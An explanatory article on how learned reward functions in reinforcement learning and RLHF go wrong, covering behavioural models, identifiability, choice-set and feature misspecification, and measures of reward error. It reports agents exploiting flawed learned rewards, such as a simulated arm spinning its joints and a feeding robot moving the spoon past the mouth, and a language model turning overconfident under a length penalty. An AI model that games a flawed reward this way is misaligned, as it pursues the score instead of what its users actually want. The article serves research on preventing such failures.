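# Errors in learned reward functions and how approximate models reveal them

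## What is a learned reward function, and when is it misspecified?

A reward function is a rule that scores each step of an agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents use trial and error to look for the behaviour with the highest total score. Video games come with a score, but for most other tasks somebody has to write the reward function, which is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward function would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted.

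A learned reward function is one that an algorithm estimates from evidence of what people want, such as demonstrations, comparisons or ratings, rather than one written by hand. The true reward function is the one that reflects what those people actually want. The learned reward can differ from the true one because there is too little data, because no amount of that kind of data could identify the true reward, or because the algorithm assumes something false about how the data were produced. Researchers call such a false assumption misspecification.

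### A cup, a table and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee to a table, and the user wants it to stay clear of a laptop on the direct route. Researchers have repeatedly used variants of this scene. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had an arm deliver a mug in a space with a table, a laptop and a person. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated an arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions.

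The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states s (where the arm, the cup and the laptop are), actions a (movements of the arm), dynamics (the probability that an action leads from one state to each possible next state s′), a starting state, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a path is its total reward, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

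G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor effectively sets the agent's horizon, or how far ahead it plans. At γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 12% as much as an immediate one.

A smaller version of the scene has four places: the start, a point above the laptop, a point on a detour, and the table, where the task ends. Reaching the table gives a reward of 10. Moving over the laptop gives −4, and moving onto the detour gives −1 because it is longer. With γ = 0.9, the laptop route returns −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, and the detour returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the best policy takes the detour. Regret is how much true reward an agent loses by following some other policy, so a policy that always crosses the laptop has a regret of 3.

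A real robot can be in far more than four places, so its reward is usually written as a weighted sum of features. Merker and colleagues used four features for the coffee task: horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the laptop feature is a penalty that starts when the gripper comes within 0.3 metres of the laptop horizontally and is zero elsewhere. With the features fixed, learning the reward means finding the weights. Other methods drop the features and train a neural network to score states directly.

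### Three ways to learn a reward

The oldest approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a reward from demonstrations. Someone performs the task, for instance by guiding a robot arm by hand, and the algorithm looks for a reward that would explain those movements. Hwang and colleagues use a common model in which the probability of a whole path grows exponentially with its total reward, and they adjust the reward until the demonstrated paths are as probable as possible. This requires a sum over every path the arm could have taken, which can't be computed exactly, so they estimate it from a sample of paths.

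Some behaviour is easy to recognise and hard to perform, and there comparisons work better. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent and asked which was better. They fitted the reward to the answers with this formula, where G is the undiscounted sum of learned rewards over a clip:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B)))

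This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking from paired comparisons. The team also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious. People took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair, and the system learned most of the tasks from between half an hour and five hours of their time.

Chatbot developers use the same method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this setting uses little of the MDP's structure. The prompt is the state, the whole reply is one action, the reply does not determine the next prompt, and there is usually no discounting.

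A person comparing two clips has no way to report that both are bad. Direct labels avoid this problem. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had people rate single attempts on a scale such as bad, neutral, good. Their algorithm draws one attempt from each class, ranks the attempts by the return that the current reward function predicts, and corrects the function where that ranking differs from the ratings. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) also explores a simpler method, which treats the rating as a number and fits the reward function to it by regression.

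### What the algorithm assumes about the person

Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people with a given reward behave. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most IRL algorithms use one of three such models. All three depend on Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. At the start of the cup task, Q is 5 for the laptop route and 8 for the detour.

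Under optimality, the demonstrator takes only the best actions:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) is the largest Q available in s

Under Boltzmann rationality, better actions are exponentially more likely, and a coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks them:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′

The user takes the detour about 95% of the time when β = 1 and 57% of the time when β = 0.1. At β = 0, the user is equally likely to take either route, and as β grows without limit, the user's choices approach optimality.

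Under maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator trades reward against keeping behaviour varied. The policy maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

where H is the entropy of the choice in each state (how evenly the probability spreads over the actions) and α is a positive weight. The solution looks like the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" version of Q that counts future variety as well:

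Qα(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ exp(Qα(s′, a′) / α) ]

In the four-place example, the two noisy models agree because no choices remain after the first move. They differ when one route leaves more options open. If the detour offered four equally good ways to set the cup down, then at α = 1 the soft Q would rise by 0.9 × log 4, or about 1.25, while the Boltzmann model's Q would not change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the entropy term as a rough model of people who know they make mistakes. Such people may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several connections they could miss.

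Learning from comparisons also requires a model of human behaviour. The Bradley–Terry formula is Boltzmann rationality applied to a choice between two clips, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes it as a widely used approximate model of human data.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect model of the demonstrator's behaviour may not be enough to identify the reward. Hwang and colleagues describe a single demonstration in which the arm curves round a laptop. The user may want distance from the laptop, closeness to the person on the other side, both, or simply curved paths. The ambiguity is worse under the optimality model, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. An optimal demonstrator also cannot convey how much something matters, because the user takes the detour every time whether the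 penalty for crossing the laptop is 4 or 400.

Even unlimited data from noisy demonstrators can't reveal two kinds of change to a reward. One is potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. In the cup task, let Φ be 2 at the start, 10 above the laptop, and 0 on the detour and at the table.

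| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to laptop | −4 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 3 |
| Laptop to table | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Start to detour | −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −3 |
| Detour to table | 10 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 |

The shaped reward gives the robot 3 for moving over the laptop and −3 for going round it. The detour still has the higher return, although anyone who read the rewards one by one would think the user wanted the laptop damaged. The returns are 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3 for the laptop route and −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 for the detour, each exactly 2 less than before. The potential of the middle state cancels because it is added once and subtracted once, both times multiplied by γ. Only the potential of the start remains, and it is subtracted equally from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies and the gap of 3 between the two routes are unchanged.

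The cancellation works only if the robot plans with the discount factor used in the shaping. If it plans with γ = 0.5 instead, the shaped reward gives 3 for the laptop route and 2 for the detour, so the arm goes over the laptop. Under the original reward, the detour scores 3 more than the laptop route at any discount factor.

The other change is S′-redistribution, which alters how an action's reward is spread over the possible next states while keeping its expected value the same. Suppose the penalty of 4 for crossing the laptop is an average: the cup spills with probability 0.1, and a sensible reward function gives −40 for a spill and 0 for a dry crossing. A perverse reward function that gives +50 for a spill and −10 for a dry crossing has the same average, since 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10 = −4. Every policy has the same value under both functions, so no demonstration under any of the three behavioural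 models can distinguish them. If the cup is fuller and spills with probability 0.2, the expected reward for crossing is −8 under the sensible function but +2 under the perverse one, which makes crossing better than the detour.

Skalse and Abate prove that, given unlimited data and a correct model, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy behaviour determines the reward except for these two changes. They also prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. A learner with the right behavioural model and enough data may therefore learn a reward whose values look strange, but that reward leads to the right behaviour in the environment where it was learned. This is no longer guaranteed if the dynamics or the discount factor changes, as the examples of the fuller cup and the shorter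 horizon show.

### Three faults, and which of them more data can cure

The usual cause of error is too little data. A reward model trained on only a handful of demonstrations learns their coincidental features, such as the arm curving left. More demonstrations of the same kind fix this, provided they vary enough for the coincidences to average out. Hwang and colleagues note that such varied demonstrations are difficult to collect. They used a language model to identify which parts of the scene are relevant to an instruction such as "stay away from my laptop", and needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that also learn from language.

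More examples of the same kind don't help when the data fit several different reward functions. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, put a cup right beside the laptop and gave four models examples of the arm moving away from the pair. All four learned to avoid the whole area instead of linking the cost to the laptop. With the two objects side by side, every movement away from one is also a movement away from the other, so more examples in that scene would presumably have changed little. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop. One model now learned a cost close to the correct one, two spread it too widely, and the fourth, an older method whose input contains little about the scene, still failed. The researchers produced the examples themselves, so the study doesn't show how ordinary users would edit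 a scene.

A different kind of data can fix this second fault. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward. Comparisons of path fragments can detect the shaping in the table above, but comparisons of whole paths from the start cannot. For example, a user who sees only the final step onto the table, once from above the laptop and once from the detour, should be indifferent under the original reward but strongly prefer the step from the detour under the shaped one. The proof assumes unlimited data and a person whose errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. These errors help identify the reward, because how often the person picks the worse option shows how much worse it is.

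Misspecification is the fault that more data can make worse. Suppose the detour is awkward to demonstrate when guiding the arm by hand, so nine demonstrations in ten cross the laptop. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that the reward for crossing is higher by log 9, about 2.2, when it is actually lower by 3. Increasing the number of demonstrations from ten to ten thousand, in the same proportion, only makes the wrong estimate more precise. In the formal account of Skalse and Abate, the true reward produces the data by one process, but the algorithm assumes another. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward that would have produced the same data under the assumed process. Guarantees for learning from ratings also depend on the method's assumptions being correct. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the true reward is always among their method's solutions if raters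 make no errors and the reward model can represent the true reward.

Whether an error is the second or third fault depends on what the algorithm assumes. People teaching a robot to carry coffee may pay attention to the laptop but forget about the robot's distance from a bystander. An algorithm that assumes they attended to everything is misspecified, because it treats their inattention as a preference. Merker and colleagues instead use the demonstrations to detect the neglected features, discard what the demonstrations seemed to show about those features, and ask comparison questions to learn the person's preferences about them. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the person answered only a few.

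### Four approximate models

Reward learning relies on simplified models of the demonstrator, the dynamics, the horizon and the optimiser (the procedure that searches for a good policy).

A simplified model of the demonstrator produces a wrong reward when people depart from it systematically, as with the awkward reach. The model can also help reveal that the reward is wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate β along with the reward. A low β under every candidate reward suggests that none of them explains what the person did.

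If the algorithm assumes the wrong dynamics, the learned reward ends up including facts about physics. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard behavioural models, any mismatch in the dynamics means the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to learn the correct optimal policy. A model of the dynamics also lets engineers plan with the learned reward in situations that no demonstrator encountered, such as a fuller cup, and check whether the user would accept the resulting plan.

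The same guarantee also fails in all but trivial environments when the discount factor is wrong or the horizon is shortened. But planning at several horizons is an easy way to check the reward. If a robot arm suddenly starts crossing the laptop at γ = 0.5 and the user sees no reason for it, that suggests something odd in the reward.

If the optimiser used during learning is weak, the algorithm compares the demonstrations with poor alternatives instead of the best ones, which distorts the learned reward. A strong optimiser steers towards behaviours that the learned reward overvalues, and these behaviours reveal its errors. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons while the agent trained kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

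## Where do the errors in learned rewards come from?

To learn a reward from what a person does, an algorithm has to assume which options the person had, which features of the scene mattered, what the person was judging, and how rational the person was. Any of these assumptions can be wrong on its own.

### Options the person never had

A learned reward can be wrong because the algorithm is mistaken about the choice set, which is the set of options a person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the flashier of two packets of peanuts and buys it, although it costs more and contains fewer peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The Boltzmann formula weighs the chosen option against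 all the options in the choice set, so if the algorithm assumes the wrong set, the same choice becomes evidence for a different reward.

Suppose a wall keeps the user from guiding the robot arm along the detour, so the user can only guide it across the laptop, or across both the laptop and a pile of papers. The user guides it across just the laptop. An algorithm that assumes the user was choosing between the laptop and the detour learns that crossing laptops is good.

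Learned rewards can also be wrong when an algorithm assumes a person knew something they didn't. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed might infer that they like walking.

Freedman and colleagues sort a robot's mistakes about which options a person had into five classes, labeled A1, A2, A3, B2 and B3. The letter is A if the best option was open to the person and B if it exists only in the robot's assumed set. The number is 1 if the assumed set is too small, 2 if it is too large and 3 if it partly overlaps the real one. There is no B1, because a set that is only too small can't contain an option the person lacked. The classes exclude cases where the person chooses an option outside the robot's assumed set, since the robot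 would then detect that its assumption was wrong.

They tested each class in four simulated grids containing patches of lava, with six random pairs of choice sets per grid. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and delay. Regret here is the loss compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so it can be negative if a robot that is wrong about those options happens to do better.

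| Class | Best option | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Open to the person | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Open to the person | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Open to the person | Partly overlaps | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only in the robot's set | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only in the robot's set | Partly overlaps | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. But the highest regret in B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. In the laptop example, which belongs to B3, the user chose the best option available, but it was the worst in the robot's set, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth. In B2, the robot's set also includes everything the person rejected, so if the person had at least two options, the set usually contains something worse than their choice.

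A1 and A2 mistakes also provably cancel out on average. If the person would choose the same thing from either set, swapping the person's set and the robot's set turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This wouldn't help with the peanuts, because the shopper effectively had one option, and each packet added to the assumed set makes the choice look stranger. The random sets also don't show how often real people fall into each class. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since the word "goal" suggests an ending. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this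 small mistake produced a regret of 0.67.

### Features that go along with the right ones

A reward-learning algorithm can attribute a person's choice to the wrong feature even when it is given the exact options the person had. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. In the main experiment, they generated the preferences from a known true reward, so the preferences contained no human error. For each task, they fitted a neural network to 52,326 comparisons, tested it on comparisons of new attempts, and trained a policy on the learned reward.

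| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so a weak optimiser can't explain the failures. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller absolute distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, high joint speeds correlated weakly with high reward, and the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. The training data contained few such states, so the accuracy test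 could not expose the error.

Steinhardt and Evans had described a similar gap between prediction and understanding. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100, a model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99% of the days.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Distractor features.** The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in a straight line as the researchers put them back. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the robot needs.
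- **Noisy preferences.** The researchers simulated people who chose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, gave less weight to the earlier part of an attempt, skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high while the policies got much worse. The theoretical result that Boltzmann errors help to identify a reward assumes unlimited data.
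- **Partial observation.** When the network could not see the food in the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The robot could do the task without this information but could not learn the reward without it.

Scratching was the hardest task to fix. The reward depends on touching the itch, moving far enough between touches and not pressing too hard. The robot still couldn't scratch even with more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and full observation with no distractors. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a successful scratch had just happened.

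Later work on offline learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed collection of attempts, found the same problem in simpler settings. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed six small grid tasks to contain coincidences. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Agents in the data often walk to the goal and stop, so calm water goes along with success, and an algorithm may learn to reward standing still anywhere. In the other three, the goal has a particular position or colour 90% of the time in training but not in testing.

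The new method chooses the most informative attempts and has a person place each one in a single ranking. In the lava task, its average return was 17.65, compared with 8.70 for the standard method. The standard method's average was low because some of its five runs learned the wrong goal entirely. The evidence for the new method is fairly weak, with p-values only at or below 0.1. No method did well on the task of finding the right door.

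### The same confusion in language models

Length and a confident tone are among the features that mislead reward models for chatbots. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. For school maths problems, they compared each wrong answer with a short correct answer and a padded version of it. An older model gave padded answers higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, gave longer answers lower scores and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models gave longer answers lower scores in mathematical reasoning.

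All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with an admission of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with such an admission, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and answer position by removing a single direction from the model's internal activity. This didn't work well for flattery or a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models.

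Removing one misleading feature can also push training towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

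There is a proof that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the testers know the true reward, because the trained model will produce answers different from those in the test. A survey of 30 published corrections found none that came with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

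Separating the features may be possible in theory. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that an algorithm can recover the relevant hidden factors even when the misleading ones aren't measured. But their proof assumes that both kinds of factor generate the text through a particular process. Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data alone can't justify the assumptions needed to identify causes.

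### What people judge when they compare two clips

The usual formula for comparisons assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They score a clip by its regret, summed over its steps:

regret(clip) = Σ [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ], where V(s) is the largest Q available in s

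P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

In the cup task, the step from above the laptop to the table earns 10, and the step from the start onto the detour earns −1. If people compare steps by partial return, they should prefer the first by odds of about 60,000 to 1. But each step is the best move from the arm's position, so both have zero regret, and a person who judges how good each decision is would be indifferent between them.

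To test whether partial return or regret better predicts people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game in which a van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They collected 1,812 preferences between pairs of clips from 50 people. The cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed.

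With small samples of these preferences, learning with the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than learning with the partial-return model. Both models did well with large samples, but the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than a random policy without those data.

Partial return also leaves more of the reward undetermined. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so comparisons can't reveal the constant. But the constant can change the best behaviour when the agent controls how long the task lasts. Suppose the robot arm can also wait at the start for no reward. If the learned reward is too high by 1 at every step, waiting forever returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while delivering the coffee by the detour returns 0 + 0.9 × 11 =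 9.9, so the arm never leaves the start.

Preferences between outcomes can also fail to show whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose an action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative is a safe 0. A person who judges outcomes without error always prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would then be a bad one. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, preferences based on regret do identify the best policies.

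*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The algorithm then learns the advantage, which is the negative of each step's regret, and treats it as the reward. In the cup task, it would learn −3 for moving over the laptop and 0 for every other step, with some constant added to every step. The advantage is the true reward plus potential shaping, with V as the potential, so with the right constant the arm still takes the detour. But the learned reward includes no credit for delivering the coffee.

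The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes people know the best way to act. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person who wants a robot to reach treasure and wrongly believes that leaving a grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, so the person prefers to see the robot move left. An algorithm that uses the regret model and is given the real layout infers that something valuable is on the left.

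Marklund and Van Roy instead add the person's own estimate of future reward to the clip's total:

score(clip) = Σ R(s, a) + V(final state)

Here V can be mistaken. The algorithm fits R and V together, so the false belief about the grid goes into V and the desire for treasure goes into R. This provably recovers a correct reward if the person ranks clips by how they imagine the future will unfold and that imagined future meets certain conditions. *SP3O* (2026) also takes a middle course, requiring people to understand only how things will go under the policy they are judging.

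Another approach is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed a chosen preference model closely after being trained to do so, or when the screen displayed the quantities the model uses. Displaying those quantities requires knowing the true reward, so it isn't practical. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. In a follow-up, people trained on one task did not follow the model in a new task, perhaps because of fatigue.

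Most chatbot training treats each reply as a single step, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say largely removes the difference between these preference models. They expect the difference to matter more when training involves longer tasks. But chatbot raters can depart from the assumed formula in other ways. The researchers cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe a system will learn from their answers.

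### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

All these corrections assume something about how people turn their goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an algorithm can't also learn how people do this just by watching them.

They describe a person as a pair: a reward function, and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy. Suppose the user of the robot arm always takes the detour. At least four pairs explain this:

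| Planner | Value of detour | Value of laptop route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: picks the highest return | 8 | 5 | Detour |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest return | −8 | −5 | Detour |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Detour |
| Indifferent: takes the detour whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Detour |

The anti-rational user has the reward −R, which is the rational user's reward R with every sign reversed. This user wants the laptop ruined but always chooses the action with the lowest value under −R. That action has the highest value under R, so the two users behave identically in every situation, and filling the cup or moving the laptop wouldn't help to tell them apart. But a robot that tried to help the anti-rational user would carry the coffee over the laptop.

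If nothing rules out any of the pairs, a robot could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to note that whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function gives it at least half the greatest possible regret.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the anti-rational user, even though such a user seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the policy must contain enough information to produce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The greedy and indifferent pairs are close to this minimum because they need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. Reversing the signs of the planner and reward also takes very little code, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one.

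They also argue that the true explanation of a human being is much more complex than these trivial ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This claim is a conjecture, supported by examples such as irrelevant numbers influencing what people will pay. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on it. Both arguments require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest.

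One reply is that a learner can add assumptions about what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and call them normative assumptions. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is one such assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational user.

Recent work confirms how much depends on these assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer watching an agent whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can learn only which action the agent prefers in each state, but if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can also estimate the reward with bounded error. Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*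 (2026) counts the unknowns when the observer must infer a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. With four states and two actions in each, there are 37 unknowns even after one reward per state is fixed, but the policy supplies only 4 independent numbers.

Adding a known bias to the algorithm's model of a person can help. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. After six days, an algorithm that assumed she was rational apart from random noise was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. An algorithm that allowed for procrastination never reached that conclusion, but only because the researchers had told it that procrastination was possible. Even modelling the right kind of bias may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With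 Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that when people don't discount the future by a constant factor, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough to identify the best policy.

The problem also matters less when an algorithm is meant only to imitate someone. Skalse and Abate point out that such an algorithm doesn't need the person's true reward, as long as the inferred one helps it copy them. The anti-rational explanation predicts the user's behaviour perfectly and does harm only when the robot tries to do better than the user.

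Another reply is to look at evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a different Alice, who is playing poker and calls Bob's bet. Her cards are very strong, but he is acting as if his are stronger. She may want the money and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and trust his confidence, and she would call in both cases. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which is true. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents that, and with a human brain, someone would first have to work out what the corresponding activity means.

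## How can the distance between a learned reward and the true one be measured?

Researchers usually measure the error in a learned reward on tasks where they know the true one. They want a distance that increases with the harm that optimising the learned reward would do, but the most obvious measures lack this property.

### Rewards that look alike and rewards that act alike

The simplest measure treats a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each step, and takes the Euclidean distance between two lists. In the cup task, the true reward R gives −4 for moving over the laptop, −1 for moving onto the detour and 10 for either final step to the table. Multiplying every number by 1000 doesn't change how policies rank, but it produces a reward about 14,700 away from R. The rewards 0.001R and −0.001R are only 0.03 apart, though they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and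 colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that both problems arise for any reward that isn't constant.

Scaling all rewards to the same size would help with these two cases but not with potential shaping. The shaped reward for the cup task, which gave 3 for moving over the laptop and −3 for going round it, is 12.4 away from R but ranks policies identically. Changing a single number in R, so that crossing the laptop gives 4 instead of −4, produces a reward only 8 away from R. Under this reward, the laptop route returns 13 and the detour 8, so the arm crosses the laptop.

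Another option is to compare the total returns that two rewards give to the same set of attempts. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried this as a baseline in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It works when every attempt starts and ends in the same states, because shaping then shifts all the returns equally. When the starting state varies, shaping shifts some returns more than others. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart by this measure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

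### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data, but this can hide a large error in a state that is rare in the data and that a policy visits often. Suppose that one step in a thousand in the coffee data shows the arm holding the cup over a sink, where the true reward is 0 but the learned reward is 10. If the learned reward is correct everywhere else, its average error is only 0.01. But with γ = 0.9, a robot that holds the cup over the sink forever gets a learned return of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, compared with 8 for delivering the coffee by the detour.

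A short calculation shows when a low error is enough. Let ε be the average absolute error, and suppose every possible step makes up at least a fraction p of the data. The error on any single step is then at most ε/p, and the learned return of any policy is wrong by at most ε / (p(1 − γ)). In the worst case, the learned reward overrates a bad policy by that much and underrates the best policy by the same amount, so the policy that is best under the learned reward satisfies

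regret ≤ 2ε / (p(1 − γ))

For the sink, this bound is 200, which is too large to be reassuring. To guarantee a regret below 1 with the same data, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. A low enough error therefore guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the rarest step in the data. If some possible steps never appear, p is zero and there is no guarantee. This is consistent with the simulated reaching task, where a reward model predicted new comparisons well but the resulting policy usually failed.

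### Training a policy and scoring it

Most researchers compare the two rewards indirectly, by training a policy on the learned reward and scoring its behaviour with the true one. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It measures what people ultimately care about, but a bad score can come from a fault in either the learned reward or the optimiser.

A policy can score poorly even when the reward it was trained on is close to the true one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) reports this for a few of 128 randomly generated rewards for Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to touch a target. These rewards were large for reaching the target but almost zero for getting nearer to it, so the arm seldom received a useful signal. Earlier experiments suggested that such policies eventually do well with more training, so judging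 by the scores alone would have wrongly put the fault in the rewards.

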